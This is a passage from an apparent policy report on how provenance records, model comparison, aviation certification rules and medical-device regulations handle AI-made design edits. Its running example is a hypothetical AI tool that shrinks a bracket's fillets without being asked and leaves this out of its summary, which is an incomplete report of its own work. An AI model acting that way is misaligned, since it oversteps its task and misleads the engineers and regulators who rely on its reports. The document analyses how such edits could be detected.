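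### A common language for provenance

Provenance is the record of who or what made an edit, from which inputs, with which tool and under whose authority. A log holds some of this information, but every program writes its log differently. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), from the organisation that sets web standards, offers a common structure with three main types:

- An entity is a thing, such as a file. Revisions B and C of the bracket model are two entities.
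- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. The editing session used revision B and generated revision C.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. It can be a person, an organisation or running software.

Named relations connect these. Revision C "was derived from" revision B, and the session "was associated with" the AI tool. The tool "acted on behalf of" the engineer, a relation that W3C calls delegation and defines so that whoever delegates keeps some responsibility for the result. This suits AI edits well because the record can name both the tool and the engineer. The record can also link the session to a plan, which is the set of steps an agent intended to follow. The engineer's instructions to the tool would fit there.

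W3C distinguishes between using something and deriving something from it. If an artist mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas, the painting does not derive from that paint. Similarly, an AI tool may retrieve a design rule such as "minimum fillet radius 3 mm" and then ignore it, so a record that the tool used the rule does not show that the rule affected the edit.

PROV provides a vocabulary and lets each user decide how much detail to record. "The tool edited the bracket" is a valid but nearly useless record. A valid record can also be false, since whoever writes it could name the wrong agent. PROV allows records to have their own provenance, so a company can record which program wrote each statement and sign the records like any other file.

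### What to record about an AI edit

An investigator who finds a cracked bracket two years later will want to know how the fillets became smaller. To answer this, the record should contain at least the following:

- The exact model and version, with its settings, since these can decide whether a part comes out right, as with Grabowski's washer.
- The complete instructions, including any standing instructions from the vendor or the company that the engineer never sees.
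- The documents and data that the tool retrieved, each with its revision.
- Every tool call, with its inputs and its result, such as a command to set a fillet radius to 1 mm.
- Digests of the design file before and after the edit.
- The person who accepted the edit, what that person saw before accepting it, and the number of the change order.

The tool calls are the most useful part of the record for finding an undeclared edit, because they show what the tool did to the model. The AI's summary is a poor substitute, since it left out the fillets. For the same reason, the CAD or PLM program that carries out the commands should write this part of the record. Some tools write and run a script. For those, the record must include the whole script, and someone must be able to read it.

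It is easy to forget to record what the approver saw. "Approved by the engineer" could mean that she examined a coloured comparison of both brackets or that she clicked a button under a one-line summary, and the first approval deserves much more trust than the second.

Engineering researchers have designed a scheme that covers much of this and demonstrated it by turning the design of an ordinary bicycle into an electric one. An AI system extracts facts from old specifications, test reports and parts lists, and engineers add others. The software tags each fact as coming from AI or from a human, then checks it against an agreed vocabulary and a set of rules, such as which properties a battery must have. Items that pass move up a level but still need a person's approval through a change request.

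The AI may use only items that reviewers have approved when it produces later answers and proposals. Rejected items stay on file so that the AI does not keep proposing them. The software stores each proposed change with the exact prompt, the retrieved items, the model version and the constraints on the output. A company can also set stricter rules for dangerous parts. For example, it could let only human-made, checked items influence safety-related designs and restrict AI-made items to exploratory work.

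In the demonstration, an engineer added a "speed regulator" that had no match in the vocabulary, and the reviewers rejected it. The AI-extracted battery and motor passed. This shows that the software can enforce its own vocabulary, but a wrong number is harder to catch than an unknown word. For example, a fillet radius of 1 mm is a valid length, so the automatic check would flag it only if someone had written a rule setting a minimum radius. The researchers did not measure how often reviewers catch errors. Their list of required fields also omits tool calls, which would be needed for an agent that edits CAD models.

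An investigator often can't reproduce an edit by running the AI again on the recorded inputs. Language models usually choose each word partly at random. Turning the randomness off helps, but tiny rounding differences between computers, or between busy and quiet periods on the same one, can still change the output. The vendor may also have updated or withdrawn the model, and the documents the AI retrieved may have been revised. A second run that leaves the fillets alone therefore doesn't show that the first run did. The company has to keep the edit itself, with the commands that produced it.

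### Comparing the old and new models

Software can compare the two brackets directly without any of these records. CAD models usually describe a part by its faces, so the software can try to match each face of the old part with a face of the new one by type, size and position. It then lists or colours the faces that have no exact match.

The bracket has 13 faces, counting the wall of the hole. Moving the hole should change three of them: the wall and the top and bottom surfaces that the hole passes through. The comparison will list nine, because the smaller fillets also change the two fillet faces and the four flat side faces next to them. The six extra faces give an engineer a good reason to look again.

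Comparing shapes is less reliable on a real casting with thousands of faces. A CAD program may split or merge faces when it rebuilds a model, which produces false alarms. If the engineer raises the comparison tolerance to remove them, she may also hide small edits. The comparison will also miss changes to material, surface finish or dimensional tolerances unless the software checks those too.

Comparing volumes is a quick check. Moving a round hole within a plate of constant thickness should not change the volume, so a drop of 34 mm³ is suspicious. But the engineer could miss the drop if the software reports mass in whole grams, because both brackets will show as 74 g. An error elsewhere could also hide it, such as a bolt hole about a quarter of a millimetre narrower, which would add back the volume the fillets lost.

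The centroid, the geometric centre of the part's volume, is another quick check. Moving the hole should shift it by about 0.046 mm, while the tool's two edits together shift it by about 0.060 mm. Software can easily measure the difference, but someone first has to work out the expected shift. Volume and centroid checks are useful for quickly detecting an unexpected change, while comparing faces is better for locating it.

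The engineer has to repeat the stress analysis on the new file to find out whether the smaller fillets matter, because no comparison can show this. Suppose the bracket carries a repeated pull of 10 kN, which puts an average stress of 50 MPa on the narrow section. The peak stress at the fillets rises from about 100 to 140 MPa. A common aluminium alloy, 6061-T6, starts to deform permanently at about 275 MPa, so both brackets pass a simple strength check, and the problem appears only when she calculates the fatigue life.

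Even then, she could miss it. Analysts often remove small fillets from a model to make a finite element analysis run faster, and doing so here would erase the difference between the two brackets. If she keeps the fillets but uses elements that are too large for them, the software will underestimate the peak stress. The summary makes this mistake more likely because it gives her a reason to use small elements only around the bolt hole.

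The declared edit needs to be checked for missed follow-on changes, because the bolt also passes through a hole in the frame. If nobody moves that hole by 2 mm, the bracket will not fit.

### Why chip designers can prove more

Chip designers often rewrite a circuit to make it smaller or faster without changing what it computes. They can then use equivalence checking to prove that the old and new circuits compute the same function.

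The software connects both circuits to the same inputs and adds logic that outputs a 1 whenever their results differ. It then searches mathematically for an input that produces a 1. If it proves that no such input exists, the circuits agree on every possible input. Testing could not establish this for a large circuit. An adder for two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and trying a trillion per second would take about 10¹⁹ years. Circuits with memory are harder to compare, so tools commonly match the memory elements in the two designs and then prove that the logic between them agrees.

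If an AI tool changed a circuit's function while rewriting it, an equivalence check would expose the change, however misleading the tool's summary was. But the proof covers only what the circuit computes. The new version could still be too slow or run too hot, and it would keep any bug in the old circuit's function. When the designer wants to change the function, the circuits should differ, so she can only prove that the parts that were not meant to change still match.

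Software can't check the bracket's function in this way, because whether it does the same job with 1 mm fillets depends on the load, the number of cycles, the surface finish and much else. Part of the idea still applies to mechanical design. The engineer could mark the area around the bolt hole as the only place where the model may change, and the PLM system could block the release if anything outside that area differs by more than a small tolerance. This rule would stop the bracket without a fatigue analysis, but it would not stop a harmful change that she declared in full.

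### Design files and records as evidence in court

If the bracket breaks and injures someone in the European Union, these records may become evidence in court. The EU's 2024 product liability directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without requiring the victim to prove negligence. It also expressly counts software and digital manufacturing files as products.

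The directive defines a digital manufacturing file as a digital version or template of a physical item that contains the information needed to make that item through automated control of machines or tools. The G-code for the bracket clearly fits. A CAD file for 3D printing fits too, since the directive's preamble gives a defective one as an example. A drawing that a machinist reads and follows by hand probably does not. The distinction matters most when one company sells the file and another makes the part, because the seller of a defective file may be liable. A manufacturer that does both is liable for the bracket anyway.

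The victim would struggle to find the fillet edit without access to the manufacturer's data. Under the directive, a person who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. It may also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which could be difficult for several thousand tool calls. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the required evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective, although the manufacturer can try to rebut this.

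The directive does not require manufacturers to keep prompts, tool calls or model comparisons. Keeping as few records as possible would be risky, even though a company can't disclose what it doesn't have. A court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove one and the victim shows that a defect is likely. A company without records would then have little evidence to defend itself with.

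Good records can also hurt the company that kept them. A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. A signed model with 3 mm fillets would support that defence, but one with 1 mm fillets would undermine it by proving that the company itself released the dangerous version.

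## What aviation rules require when a design changes

Aviation authorities try to examine design changes before anyone is hurt, whereas courts do so afterward. An airliner may not carry passengers until the authorities have approved its design, and later changes need approval too. How closely anyone outside the company examines a change depends mostly on whether it is classified as minor or major, and the company usually makes that classification itself.

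### Minor and major changes

A type certificate is an authority's approval of the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller. That design is called the type design, and it is aviation's version of the baseline. Peri's *Shop Talk* quotes the US definition for aircraft owners. The definition includes the drawings and specifications that define the configuration, and the dimensions, materials and processes that determine structural strength. Changing one radius on a released drawing is therefore a change in type design, even if everyone considers it trivial.

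The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classifies design changes as minor or major. Under section 21.93 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Changes to Type Certificates*), a minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. Changes that may increase noise, emissions or fuel use can also belong to other categories.

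Whether a change is major depends on its effect, so even a small edit can be major. It doesn't matter who or what made the edit. An engineer has to know roughly what a change does before she can classify it, so she does part of the safety analysis before anyone has decided how much the change needs.

In 2009 the FAA drafted a circular to make the classification of design changes as major or minor more consistent. The Aviation Suppliers Association's marked-up copy, *Draft AC 21.93 as modified by ASA* (2009), explains that the classification determines when and how far the FAA gets involved. MARPA, an association of replacement-part makers, objected. Its *21.93 New Proposed Standards for Distinguishing Major/Minor Changes in Type Design* (2009) argues that section 21.93 defines the two classes but does not oblige anyone to classify a change. MARPA's members had an interest in avoiding extra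 paperwork. The dispute matters little in practice, because a company that wants the easier route for minor changes has to decide that its change is minor.

European law is clearer on this point. EASA's *21.A.90A Scope*, which opens the agency's rules and guidance on design changes, includes almost the same test in point 21.A.91 and requires a classification for every change. EASA adds that the company should record its reasons and consult the agency whenever it is in doubt. It also lists conditions that make a change major, including these:

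- The company needs a considerable amount of new evidence, or has to reassess much of the old evidence.
- The change alters the aircraft's airworthiness or operating limitations.
- It introduces or affects a function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic.
- The company demonstrates compliance by a method that the agency has not previously accepted for that sort of change.

The last condition could apply to some uses of AI. If a company offered an AI model's stress predictions as its evidence that a new wing rib was strong enough, the change would probably be major because the method was new. The condition would not apply if an AI tool drew the rib and engineers analysed it in the usual way, and this guidance would not require the company to mention the tool.

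EASA's examples of major changes include a new material for a wing spar, anything that worsens fatigue behaviour, and a new data link between an aircraft's control systems and a less secure network. For the most critical software, almost any change to the executable code is major, but a change that only varies a parameter within a range that engineers have already verified can remain minor. That exception would suit an AI tool that only tunes such parameters.

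### Who approves the change

In the United States, section 21.95 lets a company approve a minor change before submitting any data to the FAA, as long as it uses a method acceptable to the agency. The method is usually the company's own engineering procedure. The FAA can inspect the procedure and sample the records later, but it may never look at a particular minor change.

Section 21.97 is stricter about major changes. The applicant must provide data that describe and justify the change, show that the change and every area it affects comply with the rules, and tell the FAA how it showed this. The applicant must also provide a statement certifying that it has complied.

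The person who checks this evidence for the FAA may work for the manufacturer. Under Part 183 of the same regulations, the FAA can delegate some of its work to private individuals and companies. A designated engineering representative may approve technical data in a particular field, such as structures. An organisation designation authorisation (ODA) lets a company set up a unit whose members act for the FAA within agreed limits. The FAA decides which findings to make itself.

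Delegation gives the FAA access to far more engineers than it employs, and those engineers often know the product better than a government reviewer would. But the manufacturer pays them. A 2020 law requires the FAA to approve new members of design companies' ODA units individually, and it introduced penalties for supervisors who interfere with their work. These protections help a delegate who wants to object to a problem more than one who relies on an incomplete description of the change.

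EASA delegates through design organisation approvals, whose holders can classify changes and approve minor ones under their own privileges. Since 2019, EASA has also been able to let them approve certain major changes. In its guidance for companies without these privileges, EASA expects them to document each classification, have a named person sign it and send it to the agency for approval. Their procedures should also explain how they control changes that their subcontractors start, which is a useful precedent for edits that start with an AI tool.

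| Change | Who classifies it | Who approves it | What the authority sees first |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, minor | The company | The company, by a method acceptable to the FAA | Possibly nothing |
| US, major | The company | The FAA or its delegate | The data and the compliance statement, although a delegate may check much of it |
| EU, minor, approved organisation | The company | The company | Possibly nothing |
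| EU, minor, other applicants | The applicant, with EASA's approval | EASA | The application and the proposed classification |
| EU, major | The company, or the applicant with EASA's approval | EASA, or an approved organisation for certain changes | A plan for showing compliance, then whatever EASA chooses to examine |

EASA exempts "standard changes" to light aeroplanes (up to 5,700 kg) from this process if the changes follow design data the agency has published and don't conflict with the manufacturer's data.

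For a major change, the applicant divides the evidence into groups and proposes how much of each EASA should examine. The proposal must consider how likely the applicant is to have missed a failure to comply and how serious the consequences would be. EASA looks at how novel, complex and critical the design is, and how well the applicant has performed before. This is a sensible way to use scarce reviewers, but a routine-looking change from an experienced applicant may get little outside attention, whether a person or an AI drafted it.

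### The independent check inside a European company

Under point 21.A.239 of the European rules, someone who did not create the compliance data must verify it before the company declares that a design complies. Companies usually appoint compliance verification engineers to do this. Each engineer is responsible for a subject, such as structures or electrical systems, and signs the documents they have checked.

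A verification engineer may catch a wrong load, a missing test or a misread requirement. Whether she catches an error in an AI edit depends largely on which files she opens. If the stress report describes the part the designer intended but the released model differs, she can correctly verify the report and miss the difference. She may also work alongside the people who prepared the data. If she relies on the same AI summary as they do, her check is less independent of theirs than the signatures imply.

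The application to EASA has a similar weakness. It must describe the aircraft before and after the change and identify all areas that the change alters or affects. A complete description would reveal any edit that the AI tool did not declare. But the company writes the description, and EASA's guidance treats drawings as an optional supplement. Unless someone compares the old and new files, the description could leave out the same edit.

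### When a changed aircraft must meet newer rules

Aviation requirements become stricter over the years, so a company that changes an old design also has to find out which edition applies. By default, Section 21.101, often called the changed product rule, requires the applicant to show that the change and the areas it affects meet the requirements in force on the date of the application.

There are broad exceptions. The applicant may use older requirements if the FAA finds that the change is not significant or does not affect the area in question, or that meeting the newer requirement would be impractical or add little safety. A change is automatically significant if it alters the general configuration or the principles of construction, or invalidates assumptions behind the original certification. Many light aircraft can keep their original requirements unless the FAA decides otherwise. A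 change so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole design again needs a new type certificate.

Minor changes are usually exempt from these requirements. The FAA's *AC 21.101-1* (2003), a circular the agency has since replaced, treated minor changes as not significant. EASA's current guidance on the changed product rule likewise covers only major changes.

If AI tools make small design changes much easier to make, their combined effect could escape FAA review. When the FAA decides whether a change is significant, it considers it together with relevant earlier changes, so a company shouldn't be able to transform an aircraft in small steps without meeting newer rules. But the FAA can do this only when a change reaches it. An AI agent might propose 30 small weight reductions to one structure, each too slight to count as major. Unless someone at the company adds up their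 effects, the FAA may not learn that the structure has lost much of its safety margin.

### How a wrong classification hides a change

If the aluminium bracket were part of an aircraft's main structure, an engineer who read only the AI tool's summary would see a hole moved by 2 mm and might classify the change as minor. The smaller fillets, which the summary omitted, shorten the bracket's fatigue life, and that would probably make the change major.

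In the United States, the company could then approve the change on its own, without sending data to the FAA or certifying compliance under section 21.97. An approved European design organisation could do much the same. The internal checks would remain, but the people doing them might be using the same summary.

A later audit might miss the mistake, because the reason for calling the change minor would look plausible and auditors can compare models for only a small sample of changes.

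EASA's advice to consult the agency about doubtful cases doesn't help with an undeclared edit, because the engineer has no reason to have doubts. A company under schedule pressure also has an incentive not to examine changes too closely, since the approval route for minor changes is faster.

### When software tools need qualification

Aviation already has rules for tools that make or check software. They are in DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, and its companion DO-330. RTCA, a US standards body, published both in 2011, and the FAA and EASA accept them as a way to comply with their regulations.

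DO-178C assigns software a level based on what its failure could cause, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Levels closer to A require more checks, such as reviews and tests against written requirements.

If a company skips or reduces some of the required checks because it trusts a tool, it must qualify the tool by producing evidence that the trust is justified. The tool needs no qualification if the company verifies its output in full.

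Suppose a program converts a diagram of a flight control function into code. Engineers can use the program without qualifying it if they review and test the code as though a colleague had written it, but they have to qualify it if they want to skip the code reviews on the grounds that it always translates the diagram correctly.

How much evidence they need depends on what the tool could get wrong:

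- A tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software could insert an error. For Level A software, such a tool needs the highest qualification level, TQL-1, which is roughly as demanding as developing Level A software.
- A checking tool could miss an error, which is less serious. It normally needs only TQL-5, the lowest level.
- If the company also uses the checking tool's results to justify dropping other checks, the tool needs TQL-4 for software at Levels A and B.

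The route for code-writing tools does not suit a general AI model well. The company must specify what the tool should do and show that it does so, which is hard when a model accepts any request in ordinary language and its inputs have no practical limit. At the highest level, the developer must also trace the tool's code to its requirements and measure how thoroughly the tests exercise that code. But most of a language model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, few of which correspond to any written requirement.

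Repeatability is another difficulty, because a language model's output can vary even with its randomness turned off. DO-178B, the previous edition, allowed qualification only for deterministic tools. If the vendor replaced the model, the company would also have to consider whether its qualification evidence still applied.

A small model with frozen weights and narrow inputs would be easier to qualify. So would an AI checker that looks for one well-defined error, because the company could measure how often it missed that error in realistic examples. Most companies, though, would find it simpler to leave the AI tool unqualified and verify everything it writes.

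Full verification also gives software engineers some protection against undeclared edits. They trace code to requirements, and at the higher levels they measure which parts of the code their tests exercise. If an AI tool added an unrequested function, it should stand out because no requirement calls for it and no test reaches it. A smaller fillet on a mechanical part would not stand out in this way unless someone had written a requirement for its radius.

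### What governs tools for mechanical design

DO-178C applies to software aboard the aircraft, and DO-330 applies to the tools used to develop and verify that software. Neither requires engineers to qualify a CAD or finite element program before using it to design a bracket.

For large aeroplanes, US regulations allow engineers to rely on structural analysis only for the kinds of structure for which experience has shown the method to be reliable. Engineers must test any other structure. This rule protects well against an unfamiliar AI method of stress analysis, but less well against a familiar method applied to the wrong model.

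SAE International's *AS9125 Aerospace Series* (2024) also sets a standard for software that an aerospace company uses but does not deliver to its customer. It covers this software from development to retirement, including software from outside suppliers. The European edition followed in May 2025. According to iTeh Standards' *Aerospace series*, it applies to CAD programs, 3D modelling and analysis tools, machine-tool programs and test scripts if they affect a deliverable product. It has clauses on verification, validation, release approval, control of changes, access and information security, and a chapter on how companies select, accept and maintain software they buy.

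This standard fits AI design tools better than DO-330 does. A manufacturer that followed it would have to control which version of an AI tool its engineers use and decide whether to accept each update. But it applies only where a company adopts it or a customer demands it, and the company decides which of its software affects the product.

The standard also excludes enterprise and office software, such as email, word processors and spreadsheets. An AI function inside a CAD program is clearly covered. A general chat assistant in an office package probably isn't, even if an engineer copies a fillet radius from its answer into a drawing. The status of an agent in a PLM system is less clear. The company should treat the agent as a design tool because it edits parts lists, but could argue that PLM is enterprise software.

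### The aerospace quality standard in 2026

Most aerospace suppliers also follow AS9100, which adds aerospace requirements to ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. AS9100 requires configuration management, which includes controlling the product's identity and any changes to it, and keeping records that match the actual product. For design changes, the company must record the reviews, who authorised the change and what the company did to prevent harmful effects. An AI-written change must go through the same process.

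The current edition of AS9100, revision D, dates from September 2016. IAQG, the industry group that owns the standard, still listed it as current in its February 2026 register (IAQG, 2026). The group plans to replace AS9100 and its European and Japanese versions with a single standard called IA9100. *Status of the Development of IA9100, Quality Management Systems* (Plante, 2024) traced the new name to the group's 2022 publishing agreement with SAE.

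The publication date of IA9100 has slipped repeatedly. *Aerospace Standard Revision* (2025), a running update from the certification company Amtivo, first gave 2025 as the target for a limited revision, then March 2026. A full revision was to follow the next edition of ISO 9001. In August 2026, Lube's *EN 9100 on the Verge of Change* (2026) put the expected release of IA9100 in late 2026 or early 2027. ANSI's *First Full Revision of ISO 9001 in a Decade Now Available* (2026) announced the new ISO 9001 in September. Companies were still gaining AS9100 certification in late October, as Evertiq's *A2 Global Electronics gains AS9100 certification* (2026) shows.

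IA9100 may do little about AI edits. Lube lists information security, product safety, counterfeit parts, supplier management and human factors among the standard's priorities, but not AI. Better information security could still help, for example by limiting which accounts can write to released design models.

### What the FAA and EASA have written about AI

EASA has done the more detailed work. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for specifications on the trustworthiness of AI. EASA presents the proposal as a response to the EU's AI Act and says it should maintain the current level of safety. The proposal covers AI systems that learn from data and either assist people or work with them (Aviacionaldia, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to add this general framework to the rules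 for each area of aviation (Bailey, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, 2025).

EASA has also proposed a third issue of its AI concept paper, which contains its technical guidance. The new issue would add reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent during the operation. EASA (2026) still described the issue as proposed in a paper for a regional conference in September 2026.

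None of this is written mainly for AI that helps design aircraft. The guidance deals with end users and operations, such as a pilot who gets advice from an AI system or an aircraft that flies itself. The part of the AI Act that applies to aviation concerns AI systems that are safety components, such as a collision-warning system. A CAD assistant that stays on the manufacturer's server would be hard to describe as one. EASA does list approved design organisations among those affected by its AI rulemaking, probably because they design the aircraft systems that will contain AI.

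The FAA's July 2024 roadmap sets out its principles and plans for AI, mainly in aircraft and their operation. One principle is to avoid treating AI as a person, partly so that responsibility stays with the people who build and use it. This fits the FAA's existing rules on design changes, under which an applicant must certify compliance and can't blame a tool for a false statement.

A manufacturer could therefore face detailed questions about an AI system that advises pilots on fuel, but none about the AI tool that redesigned the fuel pump's mount. The mount would still have to pass the same strength and fatigue tests.

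### Whether a responsible person is enough

There is a good case for leaving the rules as they are. The authorities judge the part, and a part with a sharp corner cracks the same way whether a person or a program drew it. Engineers have long approved work they did not do themselves, such as subcontractors' drawings and shapes from optimisation software. Someone remains answerable for each approval and can lose a job or a licence over a careless one. Beyond Aero relies on this principle by having a named engineer sign every output of its agents. Special rules for AI could also discourage helpful tools, such as one that finds a follow-on change everyone else missed.

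The existing rules assume that the responsible person understands the change. She has to know its effects to classify it correctly as minor or major, and she can't describe every affected area unless she knows everything that was edited. When an AI makes the edit, possibly nobody at the company knows everything that changed. Making her accountable gives her a strong reason to check, but she could still miss a change such as smaller fillets.

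This gap can exist without AI, as it did when FAA reviewers of the Boeing 737 MAX lacked complete information about an expanded flight control function. AI could make it more common by increasing the number of changes. An engineer who reviews five changes in a 40-hour week can spend eight hours on each. If an agent sends her 50, she has 48 minutes for each, and her signature does not show how long she spent.

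The case for the existing rules is strongest when the tool describes a change completely, because the engineer has the information needed to classify and analyse it. The objection to the rules is more convincing for edits the tool does not declare. The authorities could address much of this objection without new legislation by expecting companies to compare the old and new design models before classifying a change, and to explain every difference in the change record. EASA already recommends recording the reasons for a classification, and the FAA could make such a comparison part of an acceptable method for approving minor changes.

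## What medical-device rules require when a design changes

Medical-device makers, like aircraft makers, usually decide for themselves whether a design change needs outside approval. In the United States, most must also follow a quality rule that sets out how to control design changes and requires them to validate the software they use for this work.

Suppose the aluminium bracket with the undeclared smaller fillets is part of a CT scanner and holds a heavy component to the ring that spins around the patient.

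### The US quality rule

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and sorts them by risk into classes I to III. Its current quality rule took effect on 2 February 2026. FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) explains that the agency adopted the 2016 edition of ISO 13485, the international quality standard for device makers, so that its requirements would match those of other regulators. FDA's *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), the manual for the agency's investigators, notes that the adopted text has the force of law.

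The design requirements cover all devices in classes II and III, class I devices automated with software, and five other class I products, including surgeons' gloves. For each design change, clause 7.3.9 of ISO 13485 requires the company to:

- identify the change and decide how significant it is for the device's function, performance, usability, safety, intended use and legal requirements
- review it
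- verify it, which means confirming that the design still meets its written requirements
- validate it where appropriate, which means confirming that the device still meets its users' needs
- approve it before putting it into effect
- keep records of the change, the review and any necessary actions

The company could verify the bracket with a fatigue calculation or a rig test. It might reasonably skip validation with hospital staff because they never see the bracket, but it could not reasonably skip it for a new control screen.

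The review should help catch missed follow-on changes. StarFish Medical's *How ISO 13485:2016 section 7 changes impact your QMS* explains that the review must cover a change's effect on parts, products in production and risk management. The standard also requires it to cover products already delivered, so the reviewers should ask about both the matching hole in the ring and the scanners already in hospitals.

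ISO 13485 requires design changes to be approved before they are implemented. On paper, this rules out unauthorised changes, but it is weaker against undeclared edits. A company that releases a design with smaller fillets without identifying the change has broken the rule, but may not know it, because the standard does not require it to compare the old and new models.

### Validating an AI design tool

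ISO 13485 also requires companies to validate the software they use in their quality system before its first use and, as appropriate, after changes. *Quality Management Systems for Drugs and Devices*, from RAPS, a professional association for regulatory staff, applies this requirement to design and development software. An AI tool that edits released designs would therefore need validation, although the effort should match the risk.

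The FDA published advice on this in September 2025 and replaced it in February 2026 with an edition adapted to the new rule. FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) is non-binding guidance that explicitly covers AI tools. The FDA asks companies to consider each function separately, starting with its intended use. A spreadsheet that only records temperatures may need little checking, while one with custom formulas that monitor a production process may need more. By the same logic, a general chat assistant would probably need validation if engineers used it to choose fillet radii. This approach is stricter than the aerospace standard for design software, which excludes office programs.

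The company then asks what would happen if the function failed. The FDA calls a function a high process risk if its failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. The failure only has to be reasonably foreseeable, even if it is unlikely, and an AI tool changing more than the engineer asked for is surely a foreseeable failure.

A company could still underestimate the risk of its AI tool. FDA lists automated change control among the functions that generally do not pose a high process risk. That classification makes sense for software that routes forms, since a delayed form rarely hurts a patient, but not for an agent that edits a part's design, even if the vendor sells both as one change-control product.

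The FDA's examples also give a lower rating to software whose output a person checks. In one example, a system orders and delivers materials to the production line, and a qualified person checks them before use. The risk is intermediate because this person should reject a wrong delivery. If the software also does the checking, the risk is high. A manufacturer could argue that an engineer's review similarly lowers the risk of an AI edit. This holds only if the engineer would notice an undeclared edit, so a company that wants the lower rating should first show that its reviewers do.

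For high-risk functions, the FDA suggests considering scripted tests, which have written steps and expected results. It does not set an acceptable error rate. A company could give the AI tool 200 typical edits and compare each design model before and after. If it found no undeclared edits, it could be about 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 1.5 percent, provided that the test resembled real work. At 1,000 edits a year, that would still allow up to 15 undeclared edits, so passing the test would be a poor reason to stop comparing models.

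Vendors also update online software without waiting for their customers. In an example from the FDA's guidance, a device maker rents an online PLM system. The vendor sends a summary of each automatic update and its test results, and the device maker assesses how the update affects its own use and retests where necessary. A device maker could not do this if an AI vendor replaced the underlying model without telling anyone, so the contract should require notice of model changes.

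The PLM example is less useful for design edits because the company in it uses the software only for project management. The FDA concludes that a failure of access control in that software would not foreseeably compromise safety. In a PLM system that holds released models, the same failure could let an agent change the bracket without approval.

### Whether a change needs a new 510(k)

Many moderate-risk devices, including CT scanners, reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The FDA must clear the device before the company can sell it.

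After a design change, the company must decide whether it needs a new 510(k). Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), it does if the change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if the intended use changes in a major way. Because the test is whether the change could have such an effect, a company can't avoid a submission just by showing that nobody has been hurt yet.

The FDA's 2017 guidance on when a changed device needs a new 510(k) starts with the purpose of the change. If the company intends the change to significantly affect safety or effectiveness, for example by reducing a known risk, it probably needs a new 510(k). Otherwise, the company assesses whether the change could have such an effect unintentionally, including through new risks. If it decides the change could not, it should confirm this through routine verification and validation, and reconsider if the results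 are unexpected.

A company that decides against submitting a 510(k) for a design change writes an internal memo, which the industry calls a "letter to file". The memo should describe the change and explain why it doesn't require a 510(k).

For the CT scanner, the engineer would probably write a memo saying that moving the hole by 2 mm does not affect the scanner's images or the bracket's strength. She might attach a stress analysis of the area around the hole. The memo would look convincing, but its conclusion would be wrong, because a cracked bracket could release a heavy part near a patient's head.

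Under the guidance, the company should compare the changed device with the version that the FDA most recently cleared, not just with the previous version. This is a useful safeguard against the accumulation of small edits, but it works only if the company has complete records of every change since that clearance.

### High-risk devices

Most class III devices, such as pacemakers and artificial heart valves, need premarket approval (PMA). To get it, the company must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The rules for later changes to these devices are also stricter.

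If a design change affects safety or effectiveness, section 814.39 requires the company to submit a supplement and, with narrow exceptions, wait for approval. If it affects neither, the company can make the change and tell the FDA in a periodic report, usually once a year. The company decides which rule applies, as with a 510(k), but the FDA should eventually learn of the change in either case.

A company can use a faster route for a change to its manufacturing method, even one that affects safety, by notifying the FDA 30 days in advance. The FDA says changes to design or performance specifications do not qualify. This distinction could matter for AI tools that work on both the design and the factory's instructions. If a tool changed the temperature for curing a valve's coating, a 30-day notice might be enough, but if it also made the coating thinner, the company would need to consider a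 supplement.

### Changes in the European Union

In the EU, private organisations called notified bodies assess most medical devices above the lowest risk class. The 2017 regulation on medical devices requires a company that makes class III devices or certain implants to get its notified body's approval for any change that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. For other devices, the company must tell the notified body about plans for substantial changes to its quality system or its range of devices. The notified body examines technical files for only a sample of these devices, so it may never see the file for a particular device.

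A separate test applies to older devices still sold under certificates from before the 2017 regulation. They can stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk, but only if the company makes no significant change to their design or intended purpose. EU guidance treats a design change as significant if, for example, it introduces a new operating principle or energy source, or worsens the balance of risks and benefits.

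A company that makes a significant change to an older device loses the extension and needs a certificate under the new regulation before it can sell the changed version. Getting the certificate can take many months, so the company has a strong incentive to conclude that a change is not significant.

### What regulators see, and when

| Change | What the regulator or notified body sees before sale | What it may see later |
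|---|---|---|
| US, 510(k) device, significant | A new 510(k) | Design records at an inspection |
| US, 510(k) device, not significant | Nothing | The internal memo at an inspection |
| US, PMA device, design change that affects safety or effectiveness | Usually a supplement, which it must approve | Design records at an inspection |
| US, PMA device, no such effect | Nothing | A periodic report |
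| EU, class III or certain implants, could affect safety or performance | A request for approval | Records at an audit |
| EU, other certified devices | Plans for substantial changes to the quality system or device range | A sample of technical files |

An FDA inspection may not cover the bracket. FDA divides a company's quality system into six areas, including change control. At a first inspection, investigators must examine product and process changes. At later routine inspections, they need to examine only one topic within change control, which could be changes to purchased parts. They should also check that the company assesses whether its changes need a new authorisation, but they choose which records to read. Companies that join an international audit programme undergo audits by private organisations instead of routine FDA inspections.

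FDA also restricts what investigators can write on Form 483, the list of findings they give a company at the end of an inspection. They may object that the company did not follow its design procedures or that the procedures are inadequate, but not that a particular design is unsafe. An investigator who noticed the sharp corner could not list it as a finding, though she could list the company's failure to evaluate the change if she found evidence of it. The restriction is understandable, since investigators can't be experts on every device, but it means that an inspection mainly tests the process around a design.

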